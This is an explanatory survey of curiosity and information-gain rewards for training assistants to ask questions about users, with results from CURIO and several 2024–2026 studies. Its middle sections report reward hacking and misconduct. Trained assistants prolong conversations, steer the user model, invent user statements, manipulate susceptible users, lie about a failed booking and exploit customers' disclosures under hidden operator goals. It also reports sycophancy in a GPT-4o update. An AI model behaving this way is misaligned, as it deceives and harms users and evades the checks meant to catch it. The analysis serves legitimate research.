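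A safe shaped reward may still not help an agent learn. In Mountain Car, turning the distance reward into a potential stopped the car from avoiding the flag but didn't help it learn, possibly because the car has to roll back to gain momentum and the shaped reward penalised this. An assistant could face the same difficulty if a useful question temporarily makes the user model less accurate.

Another result covers bonuses for knowledge that builds up throughout training. If the potential is bounded and never falls, it can eventually rise only slightly further, and the bonus becomes too small to affect the choice of policy. This applies to information gain about a fixed environment, which is why an agent's curiosity about its surroundings can be harmless in the long run. It does not apply to curiosity about users, because the assistant's belief resets with every new conversation, so the bonus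 for learning about the thousandth user can be as large as for the first.

Lidayan and colleagues also object to cancelling an information bonus at the end of each episode, since what the agent has learned may still be useful afterwards. The objection applies to an assistant that stores a profile and will meet the user again. If the assistant forgets the user when the conversation ends, it can't use the information later, so cancelling the bonus is appropriate.

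### Recommending exercise

The first CURIO experiment, an exercise-recommendation task, suits a curiosity reward particularly well. Wan and colleagues simulated 1,000 users and based the extrinsic reward only on whether the final recommendation was correct.

| Training | Correct recommendations |
|---|---|
| Supervised training on example conversations | 54.0% |
| Plus reinforcement learning with the end reward | 68.5% |
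| Plus the best intrinsic reward | 87.5% |

The intrinsic reward reduced the share of wrong recommendations from 31.5% to 12.5%. With 200 test conversations, this gap of 19 percentage points is nearly five standard errors, so sampling variation is unlikely to explain it. The standard error does not account for differences between training runs, which can be large in reinforcement learning.

The models trained with curiosity rewards also learned to ask questions that helped to distinguish between types of user, whereas the baseline trained on the end reward asked about names and hobbies. The curiosity-trained models' success also carried over better to new users. Wan and colleagues attribute this to CURIO's models "learning how to learn" about a person while the baseline memorised. The difference in questions supports this explanation, because a name can help a model remember users seen in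 training, but the user model can infer little from it about someone's exercise needs.

The leftover term probably does little harm in this task. A fixed rule connects the user's attributes to the correct recommendation, so an assistant that learns the relevant facts has almost solved the problem. Rewarding the assistant for what it knows about the user at the end therefore leads to much the same policy as rewarding it for the right answer. The result is good evidence that feedback at every turn helps an assistant find useful questions, but it provides little evidence about tasks where knowing the user is only part of giving a good reply.

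### Teaching two kinds of student

The second experiment is a test of that kind. The assistant teaches a topic to a simulated student who prefers either stories or hands-on activities, a setting that Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues developed to study whole-conversation rewards. The extrinsic reward for the conversation doesn't depend on the student's preference. Gemini, a language model, then compares conversations from two trained assistants and judges which is better adapted to the student's true preference and which is better in overall quality.

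The table shows how often two of the accuracy-based versions beat the assistant trained on the extrinsic reward alone. A rate of 50% would mean that a version was as good as that assistant.

| Intrinsic reward | Wins on personalisation | Wins on conversation quality |
|---|---|---|
| Level of accuracy | 92% | 13% |
| Rise in log accuracy | 76% | 54% |

All the accuracy-based rewards improved personalisation, but the judge found that rewarding the level of accuracy made the conversations much worse. Rewarding the rise in log accuracy improved personalisation less but maintained the quality of the conversations. Wan and colleagues describe this version's quality as significantly better than the baseline's. However, a 54% win rate is a small advantage, and it would be two standard errors above 50% only with more than 600 independent comparisons, so it is safer to conclude that quality did not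 suffer.

The form of the reward may explain much of the contrast. An assistant rewarded for the user model's level of accuracy collects that reward at every turn, so over a long conversation the total can dwarf the extrinsic reward unless its weight is small. The assistant also has a reason to keep the student's type obvious throughout, for instance by repeatedly returning to the preferred style. If the reward is instead the rise in log accuracy at each turn, the total depends only on the first and last beliefs, so repeating information the user model's belief already reflects earns nothing more. Testing several weights for each reward would show whether the level reward is worse in itself or was too strong here.

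An assistant trained with a potential-based reward won 76% of the comparisons on personalisation. If the reward had left the best policy unchanged, adapting to the student would have gained that policy nothing, because the extrinsic reward is the same for both types. A simple explanation is the leftover term, which makes the user model's final accuracy part of the objective.

An assistant rewarded only for the user model's accuracy does not have to adapt its teaching, because it could ask about the student's preference and then ignore the answer. But adapting the lesson can raise that accuracy further, because the user model's input is the whole conversation, including the assistant's side. A lesson full of stories and a student's enthusiastic response to them both suggest that the student likes stories.

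Another possible explanation is that the theorem concerns the best policy, and training usually stops well short of it. Even a correctly cancelled bonus can affect which imperfect policy training reaches. Repeating the experiment with the final potential set to zero would help distinguish the two explanations. If the personalisation largely disappeared, the leftover term would be responsible.

If so, breaking the guarantee helped in this task. When the extrinsic reward does not depend on the user, a bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged cannot make personalisation part of the goal. Without the guarantee, the designer has to choose how much personalisation should count by setting the intrinsic weight. The guarantee would be more useful in the exercise task, where the extrinsic reward already depends on the user.

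The teaching experiment is weaker evidence about asking questions, because the simulated students often volunteered their preferred style and the assistant could do well mainly by acting on what they said. The judge was also a language model, and no human students took part, so the win rates do not measure whether anyone would learn more.

### Dependence on known types

Grounded rewards require the user's true type for every training conversation. Real users would have to supply it, perhaps in a questionnaire afterward, and some could not describe their preferences accurately. The entropy-based rewards do not require the true type, but they reward confidence whether or not the belief is correct.

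The user model also needs a set of types to choose from. Two learning styles or eight exercise strategies are easy to list, but the preferences of people who use a general assistant are not. If someone's preference is missing from the list, the reward has no true type to check against. Assuming a fixed type also causes problems. If a student asked for stories at first and then wanted to practise, a reward based on the original label would penalise the assistant for noticing the change.

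The experiments used small language models from 2024. Today's much stronger models may ask better questions even before training, which would leave less for the bonus to improve. They would also make better user models, so the reward at each turn would be more accurate.

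## How the reward is exploited, and influence over real users

Reward hacking means earning a high training reward through behaviour the designers did not want. A curiosity reward can be hacked because it depends on a user model that makes mistakes and on simulated users who may not behave like people. In the CURIO experiments, assistants learned to prolong conversations, to push students towards one learning style, and to make the user model's belief swing back and forth. With real users, an assistant could also raise its reward by changing what they want.

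### Longer conversations

An assistant rewarded at every turn for how accurate its belief about the user's type is can raise its total reward by prolonging the conversation. CURIO's formula subtracts the accuracy of a random guess, so with two types, a belief of 0.9 in the true type earns 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 a turn, or 4.0 over ten turns, the limit in the teaching experiment. An assistant rewarded for the rise in accuracy earns 0.4 only once. With CURIO's discount factor of 0.95, it loses 0.045 for each further turn that leaves the belief at 0.9.

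Wan and colleagues found that assistants rewarded for the level of accuracy or certainty learned to lengthen conversations. In a sample lesson that should have covered photosynthesis, the assistant asks how the student learns best, hears that the student likes stories and games, and spends the rest of the conversation inventing magical kingdoms without ever mentioning photosynthesis. The intrinsic reward had nine times the weight of the extrinsic reward in every version of this experiment, which strengthened the incentive to neglect the topic.

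Rewarding the rise in accuracy instead of its level removes the incentive to prolong the conversation, but it does not guarantee a good lesson. When compared on conversation quality with an assistant trained on the extrinsic reward alone, the assistant rewarded for the rise still lost 72% of the time, while the one rewarded for the level lost 87%.

Tightly limiting the number of turns is a simpler remedy. In the exercise task, where the assistant had only a few turns before making a recommendation, rewarding the level of accuracy led to 84% correct recommendations, close to the best version's 87.5%.

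### Steering towards one type

An assistant rewarded only for certainty can increase its reward by skewing the user model's predictions. Suppose half of all students prefer stories and half prefer hands-on activities. A teacher talks about hands-on activities in every lesson, which leads the user model to assign "hands-on" a probability of 0.9 for every student. Entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47, so the teacher receives a reward of 0.53 bits per student without learning anything about their preferences.

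A grounded reward removes this gain. If the reward is the rise in accuracy, the teacher gains 0.4 with half of the students and loses 0.4 with the others, for an average of zero. If the reward is the rise in log accuracy, the teacher gains 0.85 bits with half and loses 2.32 bits with the others, for an average loss of 0.74 bits.

The teaching experiment shows the difference clearly. The table gives each version's win rate on personalisation against the assistant trained only on the extrinsic reward.

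| Intrinsic reward | One type of student | The other type | All students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of certainty | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Fall in entropy | 0% | 96% | 48% |
| Rise in log accuracy | 73% | 78% | 76% |

The two certainty-based rewards produced assistants that suited one type of student almost perfectly and the other not at all. Average personalisation appeared unchanged, so an evaluation that reported only the average would have missed this.

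The fall in entropy is a potential-based reward, but this does not prevent steering, because the assistant gets the same reward whether it ends the conversation certain of the wrong user type or equally certain of the right one.

In a sample conversation from this version, the student says they like stories and games. The teacher responds with a simulation, a model plant and "more interactive activities". In its first turn, the teacher also writes lines that seem to belong to the student, including "I prefer interactive learning!" The user model reads the whole conversation, so it may treat these lines as evidence. Showing it only the student's messages would prevent this, but the student's own replies can also mislead it. This student agrees to every suggestion and says things like "I'm all for it!"

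Certainty-based rewards did much less harm in the exercise task, where rewarding the fall in entropy led to 84% correct recommendations. The extrinsic reward there depended on the user's true type, so an assistant that steered the user model towards the wrong type would probably lose that reward. In the teaching task, the extrinsic reward was the same for both types, so the assistant lost little by steering.

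The assistant trained only on that extrinsic reward also learned to exploit it. It proposed a "role-playing video" that mixed the two learning styles, which the reward model scored highly even though it matched neither type of student.

### Swings in belief

The worst results came from rewarding the size of each shift in belief, which Wan and colleagues call information gain. Suppose the probability of the true type rises from 0.5 to 0.9, falls to 0.1 and returns to 0.9. The first shift earns 0.37 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and all three earn 3.88. The last two shifts earn most of the reward, but the net gain in accuracy is still the 0.4 from the first.

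Wan and colleagues report that the trained assistant learned to cause sharp swings between consecutive turns. It won only 7% of comparisons on personalisation and 1% on conversation quality against the assistant trained on the extrinsic reward alone.

If the reward can be negative, the assistant gains nothing by letting its accuracy fall and then raising it again. When the reward is the change in log accuracy, the negative reward at the second step exactly cancels the positive reward at the third, so the whole sequence yields 0.59 nats, the same as the first step alone.

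### What an exact belief would prevent

Steering and swings both exploit errors in the user model. In the back-pain example, with an exact Bayesian belief, the rise in log accuracy, the fall in entropy and the size of the shift were equal on average. This holds for every question if the initial probabilities are right and there is no discounting.

The proof starts with the rise in log accuracy. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, use Bayes' rule to show that for a reply o from a user of type u*,

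log b′(u*) − log b(u*) = log [ P(o | u*) / P(o) ]

The reward is large when this type of user is much more likely than others to give this reply. Its average over all types and replies is

Σ b(u) P(o | u) log [ P(o | u) / P(o) ]

which is the expected information gain of the question.

The size of the shift is Σ b′(u) log [ b′(u) / b(u) ], and we average it over replies, weighting each by P(o). Bayes' rule gives P(o) b′(u) = b(u) P(o | u) and b′(u) / b(u) = P(o | u) / P(o). Substituting both into the average gives the same sum.

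For the fall in entropy, the proof also needs the fact that the new belief, averaged over all possible replies, equals the old one:

Σ P(o) b′(u) = b(u)

This lets us write the old entropy, −Σ b(u) log b(u), as an average of −log b(u) under the new beliefs. Subtracting the average new entropy leaves the average of Σ b′(u) log [ b′(u) / b(u) ], which is again the expected information gain.

The equation for the average belief also shows why nobody can steer an exact user model. Before the user replies, the expected change in the probability of each type is zero, whatever the assistant says. If an assistant can reliably push the belief towards hands-on learning, the user model must be updating on something that isn't evidence of the user's type.

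An exact belief can still swing in an unusual conversation, but too rarely to be exploited for reward. The expected shifts over a whole conversation total at most the starting entropy, which is 0.69 nats for two equally likely types. A sequence with a reward of 3.88 nats would therefore have to be rare.

(Exactness would not stop an assistant from prolonging conversations if the reward is a level. That problem comes from the formula and not from the user model.)

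CURIO's user model, Gemma 7B, stayed fixed during training, so the policy could keep exploiting any error it found in the model. Retraining the user model on the policy's latest conversations might correct some of these errors, but would require knowing those users' true types.

Researchers can roughly check for steering without knowing any individual's type. If half of the students prefer stories, the user model's final beliefs should average about 50% for stories. An average of 10% would reveal steering. But passing the check would not prove the beliefs are accurate, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

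Grounded rewards avoid the problem more directly, but the user's true type is rarely known outside simulation. Wan and colleagues suggest training a user model on behaviour such as clicks and final choices. But the assistant influences those choices. If it recommends a gym membership and the user buys one, the purchase seems to confirm that a gym was right for that user.

### Simulators that cooperate too readily

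Even a grounded reward can lead to bad questions if the simulated user is too helpful. Bose and colleagues trained one version of their question-asking model with a simulated user who added a sentence or two of explanation to each answer. The model began to make up statements and attribute them to the user. In the conversation they show, every question opens with "You mentioned" or "You also mentioned", followed by a preference or knowledge that the user had never brought up, such as knowledge of complications from blood transfusions in one question.

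The simulated user never objected, and usually replied that it had no strong preference or that the model should decide. Four of the five questions revealed nothing useful, and the model didn't find either of the user's two real preferences. Because the simulated user accepted the model's false statements, training did little to discourage them.

In their main comparison, Bose and colleagues required simulated users to give minimal answers, but this does not directly penalise false statements. A more specific remedy would be a simulator that corrects false statements, as many people would.

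Deng and colleagues saw a different exploit while training a model to ask clarifying questions for an assistant that uses software tools. Their first simulator was supposed to reveal its goal gradually, and it revealed the next part when the model asked vaguely whether there was any additional information. The model soon asked mostly that question. This earned high rewards in training, but it led to unnatural loops in the conversation and failed in more complex situations, where the model had to ask for a particular detail.

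The problem in this case was the simulated user, which treated every invitation to speak as a request for the next item on its list. The user model was not at fault, since the vague question did produce information about the true goal and the reward correctly registered an improvement.

For training, the researchers switched to a stricter simulator. It answers a vague question with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked", and it reveals a detail only when the question is specific and relevant. If the model outputs the placeholder text from its instructions instead of a question, the simulator replies "Who are you talking to?" The researchers kept the standard simulator for testing, so the trained model could not succeed just by fitting the strict one.

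A strict simulator is also biased. A real customer may well remember something important when asked whether there is anything else, but a model trained only with strict users never learns when that question is worth asking. Varying how forthcoming the simulated users are would probably be better than making them all equally strict.

### Changing the user to fit the prediction

A simulated student's preference stays fixed because it is part of the student's profile. A real student who spends an hour on hands-on activities may come to prefer them, or at least say so. The assistant can then increase its reward by changing the user's preference, even if the reward is based on what the user honestly reports.

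Suppose again that a teacher treats all students as hands-on learners, and the user model gives this type a probability of 0.9 for every student. Afterwards, the operator asks the students what they prefer and uses their answers as the true types. If nobody has changed, half of the students prefer stories and the average accuracy is 0.5. If half of the story-lovers now report that they prefer hands-on activities, the average accuracy rises to 0.7. The teacher's predictions have improved because more students fit them, even though it has learned nothing about the students.

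*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts users' preferences towards commercially or politically valuable ones and then appears to serve their wishes. This is an argument about what could happen over long periods of use, not an experimental result. Experiments have mostly tested more immediate forms of influence.

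### Learning which users to exploit

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, over repeated rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful desire, such as a temptation to use drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged it. The model had already been safety-trained and its behavior was almost entirely appropriate at first, but within a few rounds it learned to encourage such desires.

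The researchers then made only some users susceptible in this way. Background information suggested that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the rest gave sensible feedback. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged harmful behaviour only when talking to them. Removing the explicit description of these users as gullible did not prevent this.

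An assistant that can tell users apart can earn more approval by giving harmful replies only to susceptible users. Suppose that 2% of users are susceptible and approve only of the harmful reply, while everyone else approves only of the good one. Giving everyone the harmful reply earns approval from 2% of users, and giving everyone the good reply earns it from 98%. An assistant that identifies each user's type can reach 100%, but the extra two percentage points come entirely from harming vulnerable people.

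Targeting also makes the harm harder to detect. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original model on standard tests of flattery and toxicity, because most test questions contain no sign that the user is susceptible.

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards:

- **Safety data.** They mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training, but this did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when such examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on safety tests, so it could have given its developers false confidence.
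- **Filtering.** They used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped. But in a setting where a booking tool failed, a model that had previously lied about completing the booking learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

The experiments show that a small minority of users who reward harmful behaviour can be enough for a model to learn it. They don't measure how many real users would reward it, because the researchers simulated the users and designed their feedback to reward harm. The conversations were only one or two turns long because training on longer ones was unstable.

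### What approval from real users rewarded

Companies have trained assistants on feedback from real users, with milder but related results. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict "Love" reactions, the heart emojis that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a message. They combined this model with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, then tested three versions of the assistant on live users, with at least a million prompts each.

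| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart (a "Love" reaction) at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The assistant learned to say goodbye, sometimes when the user had only greeted it. Both versions trained on Love reactions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Many of these questions were probably polite offers of further help rather than attempts to learn about the user. Still, the result shows that rewarding immediate approval can train an assistant to ask fewer questions, while a curiosity reward is meant to make it ask more.

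Han and colleagues found that a lower weight limited the problem but also eliminated most of the extra reactions. They suggest counting predicted reactions only when a reply also scores high on helpfulness, but they did not test this. They describe a full solution as an open problem.

OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened its main reward signal. This case is evidence that user approval can be a bad reward, but not that it leads a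 model to target vulnerable users, because OpenAI has not said that the model singled them out.

### Using what users disclose

An assistant that is good at learning about its user can also be useful to someone else. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models as customer-service assistants. They first recorded which of two options each model recommended, then gave it an instruction, hidden from the customer, to promote the other one.

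In one scenario, an airline passenger who is short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without the hidden goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 trials. With it, the model cited the passenger's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the operator's choice, and 12 used the customer's distress or money trouble to do so. The remaining model, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted the operator's choice in at most 2.1% of replies. To isolate the effect of what customers disclosed, Jiang and colleagues compared messages that differed only in that disclosure, such as whether the customer was short of money. In the nine open-weight models, the hidden goal raised the rate of exploitative replies by 10.4 percentage points more for customers with money trouble than for those without, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers than for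 calm ones. Admitting to little knowledge of the subject had the opposite effect.

These models followed a prompt and had not been trained to exploit anyone. The customers were also simulated, so the experiment measures what the assistants attempted, not whether it would have worked. Jiang and colleagues cite a study with real people in which advisers based on GPT-4o had a hidden objective. Participants' odds of choosing the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, but they still rated the advisers as helpful, so user satisfaction is a poor safeguard.

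*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation (2026)* measured how often models tried to manipulate people and how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed. Its experiments covered public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India. According to Jiang and colleagues' summary, how often a model tries to manipulate people does not reliably predict how well it succeeds. Counting manipulative messages, as a filter does, is therefore an unreliable way to estimate the harm they cause.

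Outside auditors could look for exploitation in transcripts. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors that recognised it with 79% accuracy, while language models without this training averaged 62% at best. The detectors did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data.

The 79% figure also comes from a test set in which half of the examples were exploitative. If only 5% of real sales messages were exploitative, and the detector were right 79% of the time on both exploitative and non-exploitative messages, about one in six flagged messages would be exploitative. The detector could help auditors decide which transcripts to read, but its flags alone would not be reliable enough to decide whom to penalise.

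### No single standard for what the user wants

Preventing unwanted influence requires a standard for what the user wants, which is hard to define if the assistant can change the user's wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They extend a Markov decision process so that the person's reward function depends on a mental state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change that state.

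In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first Bob would rate this at −100, but once it has made him a believer, he rates further exposure at +100. Over three turns, the ratings total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximises the total of the ratings Bob gives at the time will convert him. The original Bob would want the system never to show him such material, while the converted Bob would want it always to do so, so no policy is best for both.

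Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find a weakness in each.

| Standard for judging the assistant | Weakness |
|---|---|
| The user's view at each moment | Rewards changing users so that they are easier to please |
| The user's view at the end | Permits any influence that the user ends up approving of |
| The user's view at the start | Holds users to views they might have outgrown |
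| The views the user would have had without the assistant | Gives no credit for helping users to improve their views |
| The user's view at each moment, with any influence on it forbidden | May leave the assistant almost nothing to do |
| The user's immediate reaction only | Ignores delayed harm |
| One view that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose that view |
| Every view the user could come to hold | May permit nothing if these views conflict |

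The rewards discussed so far correspond roughly to the first three standards. Thumbs-up ratings use the user's view at the moment of rating, a questionnaire after the conversation uses the view at the end, and CURIO's fixed label uses the view at the start.

An assistant judged by the user's initial view gains nothing by changing that standard, but it can still change the person. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition will push him into that life and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

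Changing how far ahead the assistant plans is not a reliable solution either. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. This can help when the harm eventually shows up in users' ratings. Clickbait, for example, attracts attention at first but erodes trust, so a system that looks only one step ahead will overuse it. But a longer horizon also gives a system more time to influence people and benefit from the result. In a simplified model where a user can change irreversibly from one reward function to another, Carroll and colleagues prove that if the changed user gives higher average ratings than the original user ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will always bring about the change.

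Their own proposal, unambiguous desirability, is the last standard in the table. It allows a policy only if every version of the user that could result would consider it at least as good as having no assistant. This would rule out converting Bob but still allow influence that all versions of a person welcome. To apply it, a designer would have to predict how each version would judge the assistant. When the versions disagree strongly, the only permitted policy may be to do nothing. This would seriously restrict a tutor or a therapy chatbot, because people often use these in order to change.

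## Rewarding a question for what it adds to the result

CURIO's grounded rewards compare the belief about a user with a label from a fixed list, such as "prefers stories". A question earns credit for revealing the label even if the final reply doesn't improve. Several methods from 2026 replace the label with a text: the user's goal, the correct answer to the user's question, or the details the finished result should contain. The closer a question's answer brings the assistant to that text, the higher the question's reward. Datasets often already include such a text, so nobody has to define user types. However, most of these methods are designed to find missing facts about a task, and only some also cover preferences.

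### The user's goal as the target

Deng and colleagues train a *clarifier*, a small language model that works alongside an assistant that uses software tools. After each tool call, the clarifier either asks the customer a question or stays silent. It looks for missing task facts, such as a detail that a failed tool call needed. Its reward is

R = (1/L) [ log P(G | x, q, o) − log P(G | x) ]

where G is the text of the customer's true goal, L is its length in tokens (the word fragments a language model processes), x is the conversation so far, q is the question and o is the reply. The model estimates how probable each token of the goal is, given the tokens before it, so it needs no list of possible goals. This is CURIO's rise in log accuracy with a passage of text in place of a type. Silence leaves the two terms equal and earns zero. A pointless question can make the goal less probable, which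 earns a negative reward.

After about 200 training steps, the average reward was 0.15. For a 40-token goal, this means the exchange made the full text about 400 times as probable, since e^(0.15 × 40) ≈ 400.

The researchers trained the clarifier on retail tasks from τ-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. They tested it on 115 new retail tasks and on 50 tasks from the airline domain, which it had not seen. The table shows the assistant's success rate.

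| Clarifier | Retail | Airline | Average | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 15.4% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Trained on a judge's rating of question quality | 18.3% | 8.0% | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| Trained on log P(G \| x, q, o) alone | 15.6% | 10.0% | 12.8% | 2.4 |
| Trained on the rise in log-probability | 18.3% | 17.3% | 17.8% | 1.3 |

On average, only the clarifier trained on the rise in log-probability did better than no clarifier, and it asked the fewest questions. The gains were small, at 1.8 points on 115 retail tasks (two extra tasks) and 3 points on 50 airline tasks (one or two). Clarification also had little room to improve results, because the assistant succeeded only 18% of the time even when the researchers gave it the customer's full intent at the start. Most of its failures therefore had causes other than missing information.

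The results with and without subtracting log P(G | x) from log P(G | x, q, o) differ by 5 points, which is puzzling. The training algorithm compares questions asked at the same point in a conversation, where log P(G | x) is the same for all of them, so subtracting it should not change which questions the algorithm favours. The researchers may have scored silence differently in the two versions, or training runs may vary this much.

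Tests with five assistants provide somewhat broader support. Average success rose from 23.6% without a clarifier to about 27% with the trained one. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved most, from 33.3% to 39.7%, but a larger, untrained clarifier raised it to 39.6%. The trained clarifier asked fewer questions, 0.7 per task compared with 2.7 for the untrained one.

### Keeping the scorer fixed

Deng and colleagues' clarifier scores its own questions, so the scoring changes as the clarifier learns. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, avoid this with a method called CIGAsk, short for counterfactual information gain. It also looks for missing task facts. In one example, a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, but the table lists a figure for 2018 and another for 2019. A frozen copy of the model, which training never changes, calculates

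gain = log P(y | conversation with the reply) − log P(y | conversation without the reply)

where y is the correct answer. The assistant's question appears in both conversations, so the assistant cannot earn this reward just by working a guess into the question.

Suppose the user's reply raises the model's probability of the correct answer from 0.3 to 0.6, a gain of log 2, or 0.69. If the model then learns to guess better without the reply, the same reply might raise the probability only from 0.5 to 0.6, a gain of 0.18. The question reveals as much as before but receives about a quarter of the reward. The lower figure arguably reflects what the question is now worth to this model, but when the reward for the same exchange keeps changing, good questions are hard to distinguish from bad ones during training. A frozen scorer always gives the same exchange the same reward.

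The gain applies only to conversations in which the assistant asks a question. CIGAsk therefore adds a bonus or penalty based on whether people labelled the request as ambiguous. The assistant gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 if it doesn't ask about an ambiguous request or asks about a clear one. It gets no bonus for answering a clear request directly. The assistant also earns a reward for the accuracy of its final answer.

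The main test was PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial reports. The answer score measures overlap with the correct answer, and 1 is a perfect match.

| Version | Answer score | Asks about ambiguous requests | Asks about clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |
| Scorer changes during training | 0.607 | 23% | 10% |
| No information gain | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| No ambiguity bonus | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
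| Neither | 0.683 | 9% | 4% |

The version with a changing scorer did worse than the version without information gain. This is a good reason to freeze the scorer, but each result comes from a single training run. Changing the bonus from 0.3 to 0.1 or 0.5 lowered the answer score to about 0.70, so a gap of 0.05 between two versions may not mean much. Deng and colleagues also used a changing scorer, and their reward rose steadily during training.

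Only 16% of the requests in PACIFIC are ambiguous, so if the assistant asks about 26% of clear requests, about three in five conversations in which it asks would start from a clear request. When Li and colleagues applied the same method to another model, Gemma-2-9B, it asked about 81% of ambiguous requests and only 3% of clear ones.

The reward also depends on a competent user simulator. Replacing GPT-4o with a 3-billion-parameter model lowered the answer score to 0.677. In a check of eight ambiguous cases, the small simulator's reply matched the user's intent only once. If the simulator replies "fiscal year 2019" when the user means "first to second quarter", a good question can receive no reward.

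### Looking beyond the next reply

CIGAsk measures the gain from one reply at a time. In the hotel example, it would credit the whole gain to the second answer and none to the first, although neither is useful without the other.

One solution is to simulate what follows. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, let the assistant and a simulated user continue the conversation for a few turns after each candidate reply. The reward for the reply is the average score of the resulting conversations:

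reward(reply) = E[ score(conversation so far + reply + simulated continuation) ]

The score combines task success with a judge's rating of how interactive the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. CollabLLM can learn to ask about preferences, such as the tone of an article, as well as missing facts. However, the simulations take a lot of compute, and the interactivity rating rewards engagement even when it adds nothing to the result.

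In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) did the simulation in advance. They took 4,930 complete requests from real users of a commercial assistant, split each into what the user wanted done and the details of how, and then removed parts of each request. For example, a request to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications might become "Help me work on this article". The missing parts can be facts about the task or preferences.

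Seven existing models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked a question in response to fewer than 11% of these vague requests. A prompt that encouraged Qwen3.5-27B to ask questions raised its rate to between 38% and 47%, but the model then also asked questions in response to 43% of complete requests.

To train a model, Zhang and colleagues first build a map of possible conversations for each request:

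1. Each point on the map is a set of details that the assistant has learned. Conversations that reveal the same details in a different order lead to the same point.
2. At each point, another language model, which can see the missing details, proposes several questions. A simulated user answers them, and each useful answer leads to a new point.
3. Each question earns an immediate reward for the number of details it reveals, up to a limit. It also earns a *lookahead value*, the average result of sampled paths from the new point onwards. The result of a path is how well the details it uncovers cover the full request, minus a penalty for each question.
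4. Training makes the questions that scored above average at their point more likely.

The trained model asked questions about 88% to 91% of vague requests and 5% of complete ones. The researchers then removed the parts of the reward one at a time. Coverage measures how well the final answer matches the full request, on a scale from 0 to 1. "Unclear task" means the request gives the details but not what to do with them.

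| Reward | Coverage, unclear task | Coverage, task and details missing | Details per question, unclear task | Details per question, task and details missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| No lookahead | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| No immediate reward | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

The lookahead value therefore adds 0.06 to 0.07 to coverage. Without it, the model learned almost as many details per question but produced worse answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to short-sighted questions, which collect details now without leading to a better answer later. The lookahead value may be too optimistic, because the later questions on the map come from a model that has been told what is missing.

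Some of the trained model's improvement in coverage over the original evidently came from addressing more of what a request contains, rather than from asking better questions. Training raised coverage from 0.58 to 0.74 on complete requests, where there was nothing to find out. That is about as much as it rose on requests with an unclear task, from 0.49 to 0.64. Coverage rose more when both task and details were missing, from 0.38 to 0.67, so asking probably helped there.

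### Rewarding the share recovered

Pranav M R and colleagues hide part of a complete description and reward the assistant for recovering it. They use detailed captions of photographs, which a language model splits into separate details. They remove between one and 15 of these and turn the rest into a natural request. The assistant questions a simulated user who knows the whole caption, then writes a description for an image generator. Its reward is

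reward = hidden details in the final description / all hidden details

The hidden details are what the user wants to see in the picture, but each has one correct answer, so the task is closer to finding missing facts than to inferring a type.

The researchers start from the value of information, but their reward counts every hidden detail equally. They partly make up for this by hiding important details more often.

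They trained one version of Qwen3-8B with patient users, who answered as many questions as there were hidden details, and another with impatient users, who could stop earlier without warning. With patient users, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the hidden details, the patient-trained model 78.2% and the impatient-trained model 76.4%. When the models could not ask questions, all three recovered between 13% and 19%, so nearly all the improvement came from the conversation.

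Training the assistant with impatient users gave no advantage, though it should have taught the assistant to ask its most valuable questions first. With impatient test users, the version trained with impatient users recovered 65.9%, compared with 69.1% for the version trained with patient users.

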